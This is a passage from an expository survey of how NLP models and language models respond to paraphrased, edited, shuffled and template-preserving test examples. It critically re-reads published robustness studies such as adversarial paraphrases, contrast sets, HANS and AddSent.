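An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Its input here combines the previous word $w_{t-1}$, a summary $a_t$ of the input sentence and a summary $z_t$ of the target parse. Both summaries are weighted averages, and the network recalculates the weights at every step. This is called attention, and it lets the network focus on the part of the parse that matters most for the next word. For example, when generating an opening "when" clause, the network can give most weight to the branch for that clause.

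The control over syntax is partial. The expanded parses matched the template 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentences matched it only 51.6% of the time. Sentences generated from the true parse of the reference paraphrase, instead of an expanded one, matched it 64.5% of the time. These numbers understate the control a little, because a sentence counts as a miss even if it differs from the template by a single constituent. Plain back-translation, which is given no target syntax, matched the template in 11.1% of cases and repeated the input's structure in 28.7%.

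Some templates don't suit the sentence. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that starts with a subordinate clause, the network produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With a template made mostly of noun phrases, it produced "look at the time the thief comes", which is not a paraphrase. Even the successful version replaced "excellent burglar" with "great thief" and dropped "seem", so the network changes words as well as syntax.

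### Results on sentiment and entailment

Iyyer and colleagues tested the paraphrases on two LSTM classifiers. One labelled film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative, with 83.1% test accuracy. The other predicted entailment between paired short sentences from SICK, with 82.1% test accuracy. For each held-out example, the paraphraser used ten templates chosen at random from the twenty most frequent in its training corpus. On SICK, it paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair.

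An example counts as broken if the model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies at least one paraphrase. For comparison, Iyyer and colleagues used the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation.

| Source of the paraphrases | SST examples broken | SICK examples broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactically controlled network | 41.8% | 33.8% |
| Plain back-translation | 20.2% | 20.4% |

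Plain back-translation mostly replaces words, so the classifiers were already fragile without much change in syntax. The controlled network broke about twice as many examples as back-translation on SST and two thirds more on SICK. For example, it turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier no longer labelled it negative, although the words are almost the same.

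Syntax does not explain the whole difference, though. In another of the published successes, a reviewer's praise for characters who are "often very creatively constructed" became "often built from memory". The rewording removed the praise, so the change in the classifier's answer was partly justified. When crowdworkers labelled a sample of the misleading paraphrases, their labels matched the original in only about 77% of cases. Ten different templates also give the attacker more varied attempts than ten similar translations, and a single error is enough to break an example.

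### Language models as paraphrasers

A researcher can now get a fluent paraphrase from a language model without training anything, but a model asked to "paraphrase" may change both vocabulary and structure. A prompt can ask for a narrower change. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) prompts the model to do "exactly and only a voice transformation", or to produce an it-cleft, and to mark a sentence as "not applicable" if the change doesn't fit.

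Changes to the prompt's format alter the instructions or layout but not the test sentence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls its changes syntactic rephrasing, but it rewords the instructions for a language model that grades answers. The versions differ in the model's assigned role, the required output and much of the vocabulary. The results show that grading depends on the prompt, but they provide little evidence about syntax.

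*SCHEDBench* (2026) measures how often language models break the constraints in written scheduling problems. Rewording that changed both vocabulary and syntax shifted the violation rate by a median of only 3.1 percentage points. For most models, this was no more than the variation between repeated runs. Shuffling the constraints shifted the rate more, by a median of 11.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 7.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

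### Syntax compared with synonyms

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separate syntax from vocabulary most clearly, in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write two altered versions of each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge; 1,000 questions from SQuAD; and AMEGA, a set of open questions about medical cases.

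For the synonym version, the Llama model replaced words throughout. For the syntactic version, a parser first checked which of eight changes a sentence allowed, and the program picked one of those at random for the model to make. The eight changes are four pairs of opposites. One pair changes active to passive and passive to active, and another moves an indirect object, switching between "gave him the book" and "gave the book to him". Each change has conditions. For example, a sentence can become passive only if it has a subject and a direct object and its main verb is not "have".

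Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from 2025. The table shows the original scores of five of these models and how many points each lost.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Lost with synonyms | Lost with syntax | SQuAD F1 | Lost with synonyms | Lost with syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 89.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 94.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
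| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 87.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 86.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Averaged over all 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points and syntactic changes lowered them by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar, but their own example raises a doubt about this. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The Llama model had instructions to keep technical terms, but in the synonym version it replaced the term being tested with "Ladder of necessities". The syntactic version left all the answers unchanged.

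On SQuAD, where the synonym version had to preserve the answer in the passage, the two losses were much closer, at 3.4 and 2.7 points of F1. So damaged questions probably account for much of the large gap on MMLU. The losses from syntax are small but consistent, and 20 of the 23 models lost at least half a point on MMLU.

People may not have the same difficulty. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used the made-up verb "blorked" to test whether people and language models generalise between active and passive sentences. People's accuracy did not reliably differ between the two forms, but the models were reliably less accurate on passives. An invented verb is a harder test than a familiar one in a benchmark question, so the result doesn't show how people would do on a reworded MMLU.

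Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, and take this as evidence that size can make a model less robust. A simpler explanation is that the scores of two of the smallest models could hardly fall further, since they were 13.3% and 25.7%, no better than guessing on four-option questions. On SQuAD, where even small models did fairly well, larger models' scores fell less after syntactic changes.

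### Whether rankings survive

People often use benchmarks to compare models, so it matters whether rewording changes their order. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between two rankings of $n$ models:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, and $n_d$ is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

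With syntactic changes, Kostić and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both SQuAD and AMEGA. For 23 models, 0.87 means that about 16 of the 253 pairs swapped places. Kostić and colleagues call such leaderboards brittle, but seven of the models had SQuAD scores between 88.9 and 90.7, so losing a point or two was enough to reorder them. MMLU scores ranged from 13 to 86%, which made swaps much less likely.

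Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found stable rankings on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each of nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks five times, and left the answer options unchanged. They required only that the paraphrases keep the meaning and avoid negation, so vocabulary and syntax vary together. Across 34 models, $\tau$ was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

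Most scores fell, however. Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions and compared each model's scores on them with its score on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on the mixtures. Scores on thousands of questions vary very little from one mixture to the next, so this count shows that losses are common, but not that they are large.

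A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed answers, because some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. On average, the 34 models gave the same answer to all six versions of only 70–85% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4.1. On two of the paper's benchmarks, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 2.6 points, but the answers differed 13.9% and 9.1% of the time.

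Losses are larger when the paraphraser tries to cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a small language model to write such paraphrases, and counted a failure only if the new question passed a check for equivalence to the old one. On three sets of factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 4.5 to 9.9% of single paraphrases. It failed on 12 to 26% of questions when a question counted as failed if at least one of its paraphrases caused an error, as in the tests on SST and SICK.

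### Rewording as a check for memorised questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may do well on their exact wording and worse as the wording moves away from it. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in four benchmarks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query. It used GPT-5 to write ten versions of each question and ranked them by tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one parse tree into another.

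All six models lost at least 10 points of accuracy on Spider, a benchmark from 2018, when given the rewordings furthest from the original questions. Their accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, a benchmark from 2023. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the Spider questions in training. They argue that general trouble with unfamiliar syntax would have lowered both scores.

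To separate syntax from vocabulary, they compared only paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still declined with syntactic distance. Accuracy also declined when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the paraphrases, though the losses at the furthest rank were then 6 to 8 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on the paraphraser.

Their examples suggest two further problems. First, a paraphrase changed "all distinct countries" of certain singers in a Spider question to "the unique countries", and the model left out the command DISTINCT, which removes repeated results. The synonym probably caused the error, since the original question contained the command's name. Second, GPT-5 had the correct query in its prompt when it wrote the paraphrases. In a BIRD question, it replaced a description of a school district with "DOC 52", the code that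 the query needs. Such hints could make a paraphrase easier than the original and hide a loss of accuracy on BIRD.

### Rewording the questions a model got wrong

Rewording can also help a model. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) matched each arithmetic problem that a model had failed with the solved problem whose parse was most similar, then prompted a language model to rewrite the failed problem in that structure. It tested this on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37.8 to 46.0% and Qwen's from 84.5 to 88.9%, so Gemma solved about 13% of the problems it had failed and Qwen about 28%.

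Williamson and colleagues conclude that many errors came from unfamiliar syntax rather than difficulty with the mathematics. But they reworded only the failed problems, so accuracy could not go down. Other studies have found that rewording also turns right answers into wrong ones, and models might have solved some of the failed problems after any rewording. The new versions can also be simpler in other ways. One problem begins with Luke at the beach noticing something about his sandcastles, while the reworded version immediately gives the number of levels and how their sizes are related.

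They also report that the failed GSM8K problems were syntactically more complex. However, their measure of complexity includes a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem, so longer problems almost always score higher. Longer problems also often need more steps. A better test of their explanation would reword every problem, solved or not, and compare familiar structures with unfamiliar ones of the same length.

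## Changing the meaning while keeping the wording or syntax

A model can pass a paraphrase test by ignoring sentence structure, so researchers also test for overstability. They make a small edit that changes the correct answer and check whether the model's answer changes too.

### Contrast sets

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". A parser has to attach the phrase to a different word in each sentence, although the words before it are identical.

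Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wrote this pair and many like it. They propose that the experts who create a dataset should also edit some of its test examples, slightly but usually enough to change the correct label. For an original example $x$, with $d$ for the distance between two texts and $\epsilon$ for a small number, the nearby examples and their correct labels are

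$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this neighbourhood. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for $d$ and rely on the experts to judge which edits are small.

They call contrast sets almost the opposite of adversarial examples, because the edits change the correct answer. The writers also don't consult a model, so the edits don't favour or penalise one model's quirks.

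Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. For $N$ sets,

$$\mathrm{Con}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x_i) \cup \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big]$$

In these four invented examples, the hypothesis is always "The actor paid the judge." The last two columns give the predictions of two simple rules. One predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, and the other also requires "actor" to come before "judge".

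| Premise | Correct answer | Shared words | Shared words in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actor paid the judge after the trial. | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| The judge paid the actor after the trial. | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge after the trial. | Non-entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| The judge was paid by the actor after the trial. | Entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |

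Each rule gets two of the four right, so its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency is zero. Random guessing would get the whole set right one time in sixteen.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose there are four such sets. A model that makes one mistake in each has 75% accuracy and zero consistency. A model that gets three sets entirely right and one entirely wrong also has 75% accuracy, but 75% consistency.

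### How far scores fell

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are the results for seven of them. The scores are accuracy, except for DROP and Quoref (F1) and parsing (the share of the edited attachments the parser got right).

| Dataset and task | Edits per set | Original | Edited | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
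| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an opinion support a claim? | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a phrase refer to? | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
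| UD English: parsing | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

All ten scores fell, by between 5 and 26 points. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, team members tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES (a reading test not in the table) and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell further on all four, but the greater difficulty of the edited examples might account for nearly half of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref.

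Interpreting consistency requires knowing the size of the sets. If the BoolQ model's errors were independent, it would get an average-sized set entirely right about 17% of the time. It got 59% of the sets entirely right, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few sets.

The parser has the opposite pattern. If its errors were independent, it would get both sentences of a pair right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. If each sentence counts once, it got exactly one of the two right in about 76% of pairs, as a parser with a fixed preference for one attachment would. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it attaches the phrase to whichever of "demanded" and "talks" goes better with "with", and largely ignores the rest of the phrase. The same parser scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test, where cases like this are too rare to affect the score much.

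The parsing result is direct evidence about syntax, but most of the other results are not. The IMDb edits, for example, turn "it all fails miserably" into praise by changing the words. DROP includes both kinds of edit. The model tested on DROP scored an F1 of 67.5 when the editors added a reasoning step to the question, but 47.3 when they changed the order of events.

All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and contrast sets can be much easier for current ones. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether a model can distinguish using misogynistic language from quoting or condemning it, in text that mixes Hindi and English. A frontier language model got all 416 items right. The paper calls this an optimistic ceiling because the model's instructions took the distinction into account.

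A model can also pass a contrast test for the wrong reasons, because no set of edits covers every nearby example. *CausalFlip* (2026) gives similar questions about cause and effect opposite answers, so that matching on wording should fail. It found that language models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so it added a second way of phrasing the questions.

### Counterfactual revisions

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowdworkers make similar edits, mainly to produce better training data. The workers had to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For SNLI, some workers revised the premise and others the hypothesis. One changed "An elderly woman in a crowd" to "An elderly person in a crowd", so the premise no longer entailed that there was an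 elderly woman.

BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

A little arithmetic shows what the last figure would be for a model that ignored the premise. Each hypothesis has two new premises, one for each label that the original pair did not have. A hypothesis-only classifier gives both new pairs its original answer. If that answer was right originally, it is now wrong twice, and if it was wrong originally, it is now right exactly once. A classifier that scored 69.0% on the original pairs should therefore score

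$$\frac{1 - 0.69}{2} = 15.5\%$$

The hypothesis-only network that Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 15.4%. BERT scored much higher, at 54.3%, so it was clearly using the premises. Its 36-point loss may still come partly from clues in the hypotheses, which point to the wrong label after the edit. Some of the new premises are also unlike ordinary captions. To make "A tall person on a bike" follow from a picture of a cyclist, one worker put her in a "competition for people above 7 ft".

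On film reviews, the type of model mattered more. With the same 1,707 training reviews, a linear classifier fell from 80.0% on original reviews to 51.0% on revised ones, no better than guessing, while BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 reviews, it lost about five points, while a BERT model tested on Gardner and colleagues' expert edits lost nearly ten. Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset's creators write better contrast sets than crowdworkers because they know which abilities the dataset should test. The larger drop on expert edits fits that view, although the two BERT models were not trained identically.

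Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes. They used a language model to make looser revisions that read more naturally. Such revisions may be better for training, but in a test, each additional change is another possible reason for an error.

Language models can now write the edits. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini made 3,000 edited examples from SNLI, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. Even edits written by people can fail to change the intended label. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) found 89 such failures in CEBaB, a set of reviews that crowdworkers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. A model would be right to give the same answer before and after one of these edits.

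### Shuffling the words

A more drastic way to destroy sentence structure is to put the words in random order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of NLI pairs so that no word stayed in its original position. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair and tested models trained on MNLI.

Scrambling the words of one premise produced "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". The hypothesis, about boats close to bars, was similarly scrambled. RoBERTa still classified the pair as "entailment", as it had the original pair.

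Sinha and colleagues describe three ways a model might respond to shuffled sentences. It could treat them as meaningless and always answer "neutral", guess at random, or ignore word order like a bag-of-words model and always keep its original answer. RoBERTa was closest to the bag-of-words model. For pairs it had originally labelled correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. InferSent, an older network, did so for 84.2%, so RoBERTa, the stronger model, was more sensitive to word order.

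The paper's most prominent result is less informative. RoBERTa scored 90.6% on the original pairs, but for 98.7% of pairs it gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. A model that guessed at random among three labels would almost never miss 100 times in a row:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 1$$

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this measure approaches 100% with enough shuffles. They point out that the models were very confident in their answers, which rules out random guessing. But the 70.7% figure better measures how much a model ignores order.

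They also report that two NLI experts did much worse than RoBERTa on 200 shuffled pairs, scoring 58.1% and 37.8%. This comparison is unfair, because the 200 pairs included only ones that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. On the pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before shuffling, the better expert scored 64.9%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% over all shuffled versions of such pairs. Evidently people can also guess many of the labels from the words.

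A weakness of this test is that a shuffled sentence has no definite meaning, so there is no correct label for the model to miss. A person who reads a jumbled sentence about boats, bars and restaurants can still make a sensible guess. RoBERTa's result therefore reflects MNLI, where the words alone are often enough to predict the label, as much as it reflects RoBERTa. BERT's 0% on the subject-object swaps in HANS is stronger evidence that a model neglects word order, because both versions are grammatical sentences with different meanings.

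Training can make models react to scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be undecided about shuffled pairs, which lowered the 98.7% figure to about 33% without reducing ordinary accuracy. They see room for improvement because the figure isn't close to zero. But with three equally common labels, a model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about 33%, so there is little reason to expect less. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) instead trained models to classify shuffled text as invalid, which also made them more sensitive to word order. However, recognising scrambled text is easier than working out who paid whom, and a model could learn to do the first without the second.

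Large language models also tolerate shuffled words. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), scrambling the words of the facts supplied with a question had little effect on the answers. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models the written-out reasoning for competition mathematics problems and had them extract the answer. They scored between 62 and 90% when the words were in random order, but below 3% when random words replaced the originals.

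The models may get these results by relying on the words alone, or by working out the original order, as people do with a jumbled sentence. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to restore the order explicitly. The models often recovered the basic meaning but not the exact sequence, and had particular difficulty with verbs and their objects. This suggests that models only partly repair the order, which would be enough for the example of the boats near the restaurants but unreliable for the example of the actor and the judge.

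### Part-of-speech templates

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced a sentence's words but kept its part-of-speech template, which is its sequence of word classes. This is nearly the reverse of shuffling, which keeps the words and removes the syntax. They hypothesized that if training questions on one subject usually share a template, a model may link the template to the subject and answer from a question's form rather than its meaning.

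"Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The researchers use five versions of such a prompt.

| Setting | Example | Template kept? | Meaning kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Yes | No |
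| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | No | Yes |

A model that understands the question should answer "France" in the exact, synonym and paraphrase settings. If it also answers "France" in the antonym and disfluent settings, it may be relying on the template, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To separate these explanations, the researchers compare performance within and across subject areas ("domains"). Switching to another domain's template should change an answer that depends on the original template, but not one that comes from a memorised pair.

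For a controlled experiment, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, had its own template, with wording that didn't indicate the kind of fact. All the country facts, for instance, had the form "*X* is generally understood to have a fundamental association with *Y*". The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these sentences, then gave them unfinished sentences to complete. In-domain prompts used the fact's own template, and cross-domain prompts used the template for a different kind of fact. The table gives the share of correct completions by the instruction-tuned versions.

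| Setting | 1B, in-domain | 1B, cross-domain | 7B, in-domain | 7B, cross-domain | 13B, in-domain | 13B, cross-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

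With exact templates, the largest model scored 0.94 in-domain but 0.40 across domains. Despite its size, it had plainly learned to use the form of the sentence. Shaib and colleagues also conclude from the score of 0.93 on antonyms that syntax can override meaning.

That conclusion is less secure because, in the antonym version of the country template, *X* is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with *Y*. Lacking detachment is much the same as having a connection, so a model could understand this sentence and still answer "France".

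The disfluent results count more strongly against the idea that models answer from word classes alone. The 13B model scored only 0.13 in-domain on disfluent prompts, which keep the template, but 0.84 on paraphrases, which don't. Its score on paraphrases across domains was 0.50. The country paraphrase repeats the words "fundamental association", which the model may have recognised. For the two smaller models, the gap between domains shrank to 9 and 12 points with paraphrases, as one would expect if syntax mattered. The models therefore probably learned a mixture of words and syntax.

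The cross-domain errors are also understandable. "The United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" has many acceptable endings. The expected answer was "London", because the fact concerned a capital, but the model wrote "England", perhaps because the template was the one used for countries. The researchers had removed every other hint about which fact they wanted, so it was reasonable for the model to learn to rely on the template. The experiment shows that models can learn a link between template and type of fact when the data make it reliable, but not that ordinary training produces one.

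### GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this link in models they had not trained, using instructions from FlanV2, a collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of prompt templates. In this experiment, a template counts as in-domain if the model had already answered the item correctly with that template in its exact wording, and as cross-domain if the model had failed. The table gives in-domain scores followed by cross-domain scores on two tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and NLI (E-SNLI).

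| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B, sentiment | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, sentiment | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, sentiment | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B, NLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
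| GPT-4o, NLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, NLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

Shaib and colleagues take the drops for OLMo and GPT-4o as signs of a link between syntax and domain, but the way they sorted the templates would produce drops even without one. A model will probably get the same result on a tweet, right or wrong, when a synonym replaces a word or two of the prompt. The comparison would be more convincing if they had sorted the templates by how often they occur with each task in the training data.

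The scores may also rest on very few cases, since all four of Llama's in-domain sentiment scores are multiples of one sixth and the cross-domain ones are multiples of one ninth. It is hard to see why a link to syntax would make GPT-4o twice as accurate on NLI with nonsensical instructions as with synonyms.

Llama's NLI scores hardly changed between domains, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. But the scores could equally come from a model that does the task reasonably well, since they were highest in the two settings that keep the meaning.

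Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. Of the three models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on these tasks. Shaib and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, and no later study appears to have repeated the experiment on them.

### A shortcut or a charitable reading?

Zewe introduced the study to the public in MIT News with the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which a model might answer with "France". A helpful person might give the same answer, even though the example makes the models look foolish. They would try to guess what the speaker meant, and it would be reasonable to guess that the speaker was asking where Paris is. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* makes a related point about prompts, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that conversation is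 cooperative: a model that has learned to infer a speaker's intention will respond to more than the literal content.

"Where is Paris undefined?" is even easier to repair, since its first three words are already a complete question. Disfluent sentiment prompts are also easy to repair, because a tweet followed by the choices "positive, negative, neutral" makes the task fairly obvious however badly the instruction is worded. GPT-4o's score of 0.50 on these prompts could therefore come from sensible interpretation as easily as from a shortcut.

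A better test would keep the template but ask a different question that makes sense. "When was Paris founded?" has the same sequence of word classes as "Where is Paris located?", but it can't reasonably be read as a question whose answer is "France". A set of such questions would be a contrast set for part-of-speech templates, and consistency would be a suitable score. Shaib and colleagues use a similar question, "What food do they eat in Paris?", but its template is different.

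Another kind of experiment suggests that models depend less on form than people do. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, the study with the invented verb "blorked", found that models extended a pattern to new sentences only when similarity of meaning could guide them, while people could do it from the grammatical form alone. But generalising an unfamiliar verb is a different task from answering a familiar type of question, so a model could need meaning for the first task and still use a template as a shortcut in the second.

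## Checking the altered examples and reading the scores

A model's score can fall on altered examples even if the model uses no shortcut. The original answer may no longer be correct after the edit, the researchers may have counted only the worst of several attempts, or another training run of the same network might have scored much higher. Readers can often detect these problems from the published numbers.

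### Whether the labels are right

To find out how often altered examples have the wrong label, researchers have people do the same task.

| Test | Who did it | Result on altered examples | Result on ordinary examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD with AddSent | Crowdworkers, best of three by vote | F1 of 79.5 | F1 of 92.6 |
| SQuAD with AddOneSent | Crowdworkers, best of three by vote | F1 of 89.2 | F1 of 92.6 |
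| HANS | 95 crowdworkers | 76% | 92% on MNLI, in an earlier study |
| HANS | Three linguists | 97% | – |
| Misleading paraphrases of SST | Crowdworkers, three per example | 77.1% of labels confirmed | – |
| Misleading paraphrases of SICK | Crowdworkers, three per example | 77.7% of labels confirmed | – |

The SQuAD labels mostly remain correct after the examples are altered. Adding a randomly chosen distracting sentence lowered human F1 by 3.4 points and the sixteen models' F1 by an average of 28.8. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the altered examples that one model had failed. The added sentence contradicted the correct answer in only one of them, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical mistakes, such as saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters".

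They were right to check the failures rather than a random sample, because wrong labels are more common among the failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 altered examples have the wrong label, and a model understands 90% of the examples correctly. It makes 90 real mistakes on the 900 correctly labeled examples. On the other 100, it gives the true answer 90 times and is marked wrong each time. Half of its 180 apparent errors are therefore caused by wrong labels. A model that understands 98% of the examples would make 18 real mistakes and be wrongly marked down 98 times, so the better the model, the less we can learn about it from its apparent errors.

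This matters most for paraphrases. Iyyer and colleagues took 100 misleading paraphrases from each dataset, and the workers disagreed with the official labels on over a fifth of them. A crude correction is to multiply the share of broken examples by the share of confirmed labels. On SST, this reduces the controlled network's score from 41.8% to about 32%. Plain back-translation drops from 20.2% to about 14%, because workers confirmed only 68.1% of its labels. The controlled network still broke more than twice as many examples. The correction may be too harsh, because people also disagree about the sentiment of unaltered film reviews, and the published figures don't include how often they do.

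On HANS, the linguists' 97% shows that the labels are sound, and the crowdworkers' 76% shows that the sentences are hard for ordinary readers. McCoy and colleagues had recruited 200 crowdworkers and mixed ten very easy questions into each person's set, such as whether a sentence entails itself. They threw out the 105 people who got any of these wrong, and who had spent about half as long on each example as the rest. Even the careful workers, then, got about a quarter of HANS wrong. (The SQuAD figures have the advantage of voting. If three people were each right 76% of the time, independently, their majority would be right about 85% of the time.)

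Some of these errors are familiar from psychology. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people in an earlier experiment said that Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence shortcut would produce the same mistake. But overall, the crowdworkers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, so they did not lean towards "entailment" as the models did. Because these scores are averages, people could still err in the same direction as the models on a few sentence types.

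### The worst of several tries

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent but only 3.4 on AddOneSent, although both use the same approved sentences. The losses differ because AddSent counts only the worst of up to five answers. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups of workers answered the same unaltered question, at least one group would probably answer it wrong.

The errors fit this explanation, since most of the human ones were ordinary slips. When people had answered a question correctly and then got it wrong under AddSent, their new answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

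Moving from a random sentence to the worst one lowered people's scores by 9.7 points and the models' by 10.2. Since that step affected both about equally, nearly all of the difference between people and models is already present in AddOneSent.

The effect of repeated tries is easy to calculate if they are independent. When each altered version of an example has a probability $p$ of causing an error, the probability of at least one error in $k$ versions is

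$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that an example has ten paraphrases and each flips the model's answer with a probability of 5.3%. Then

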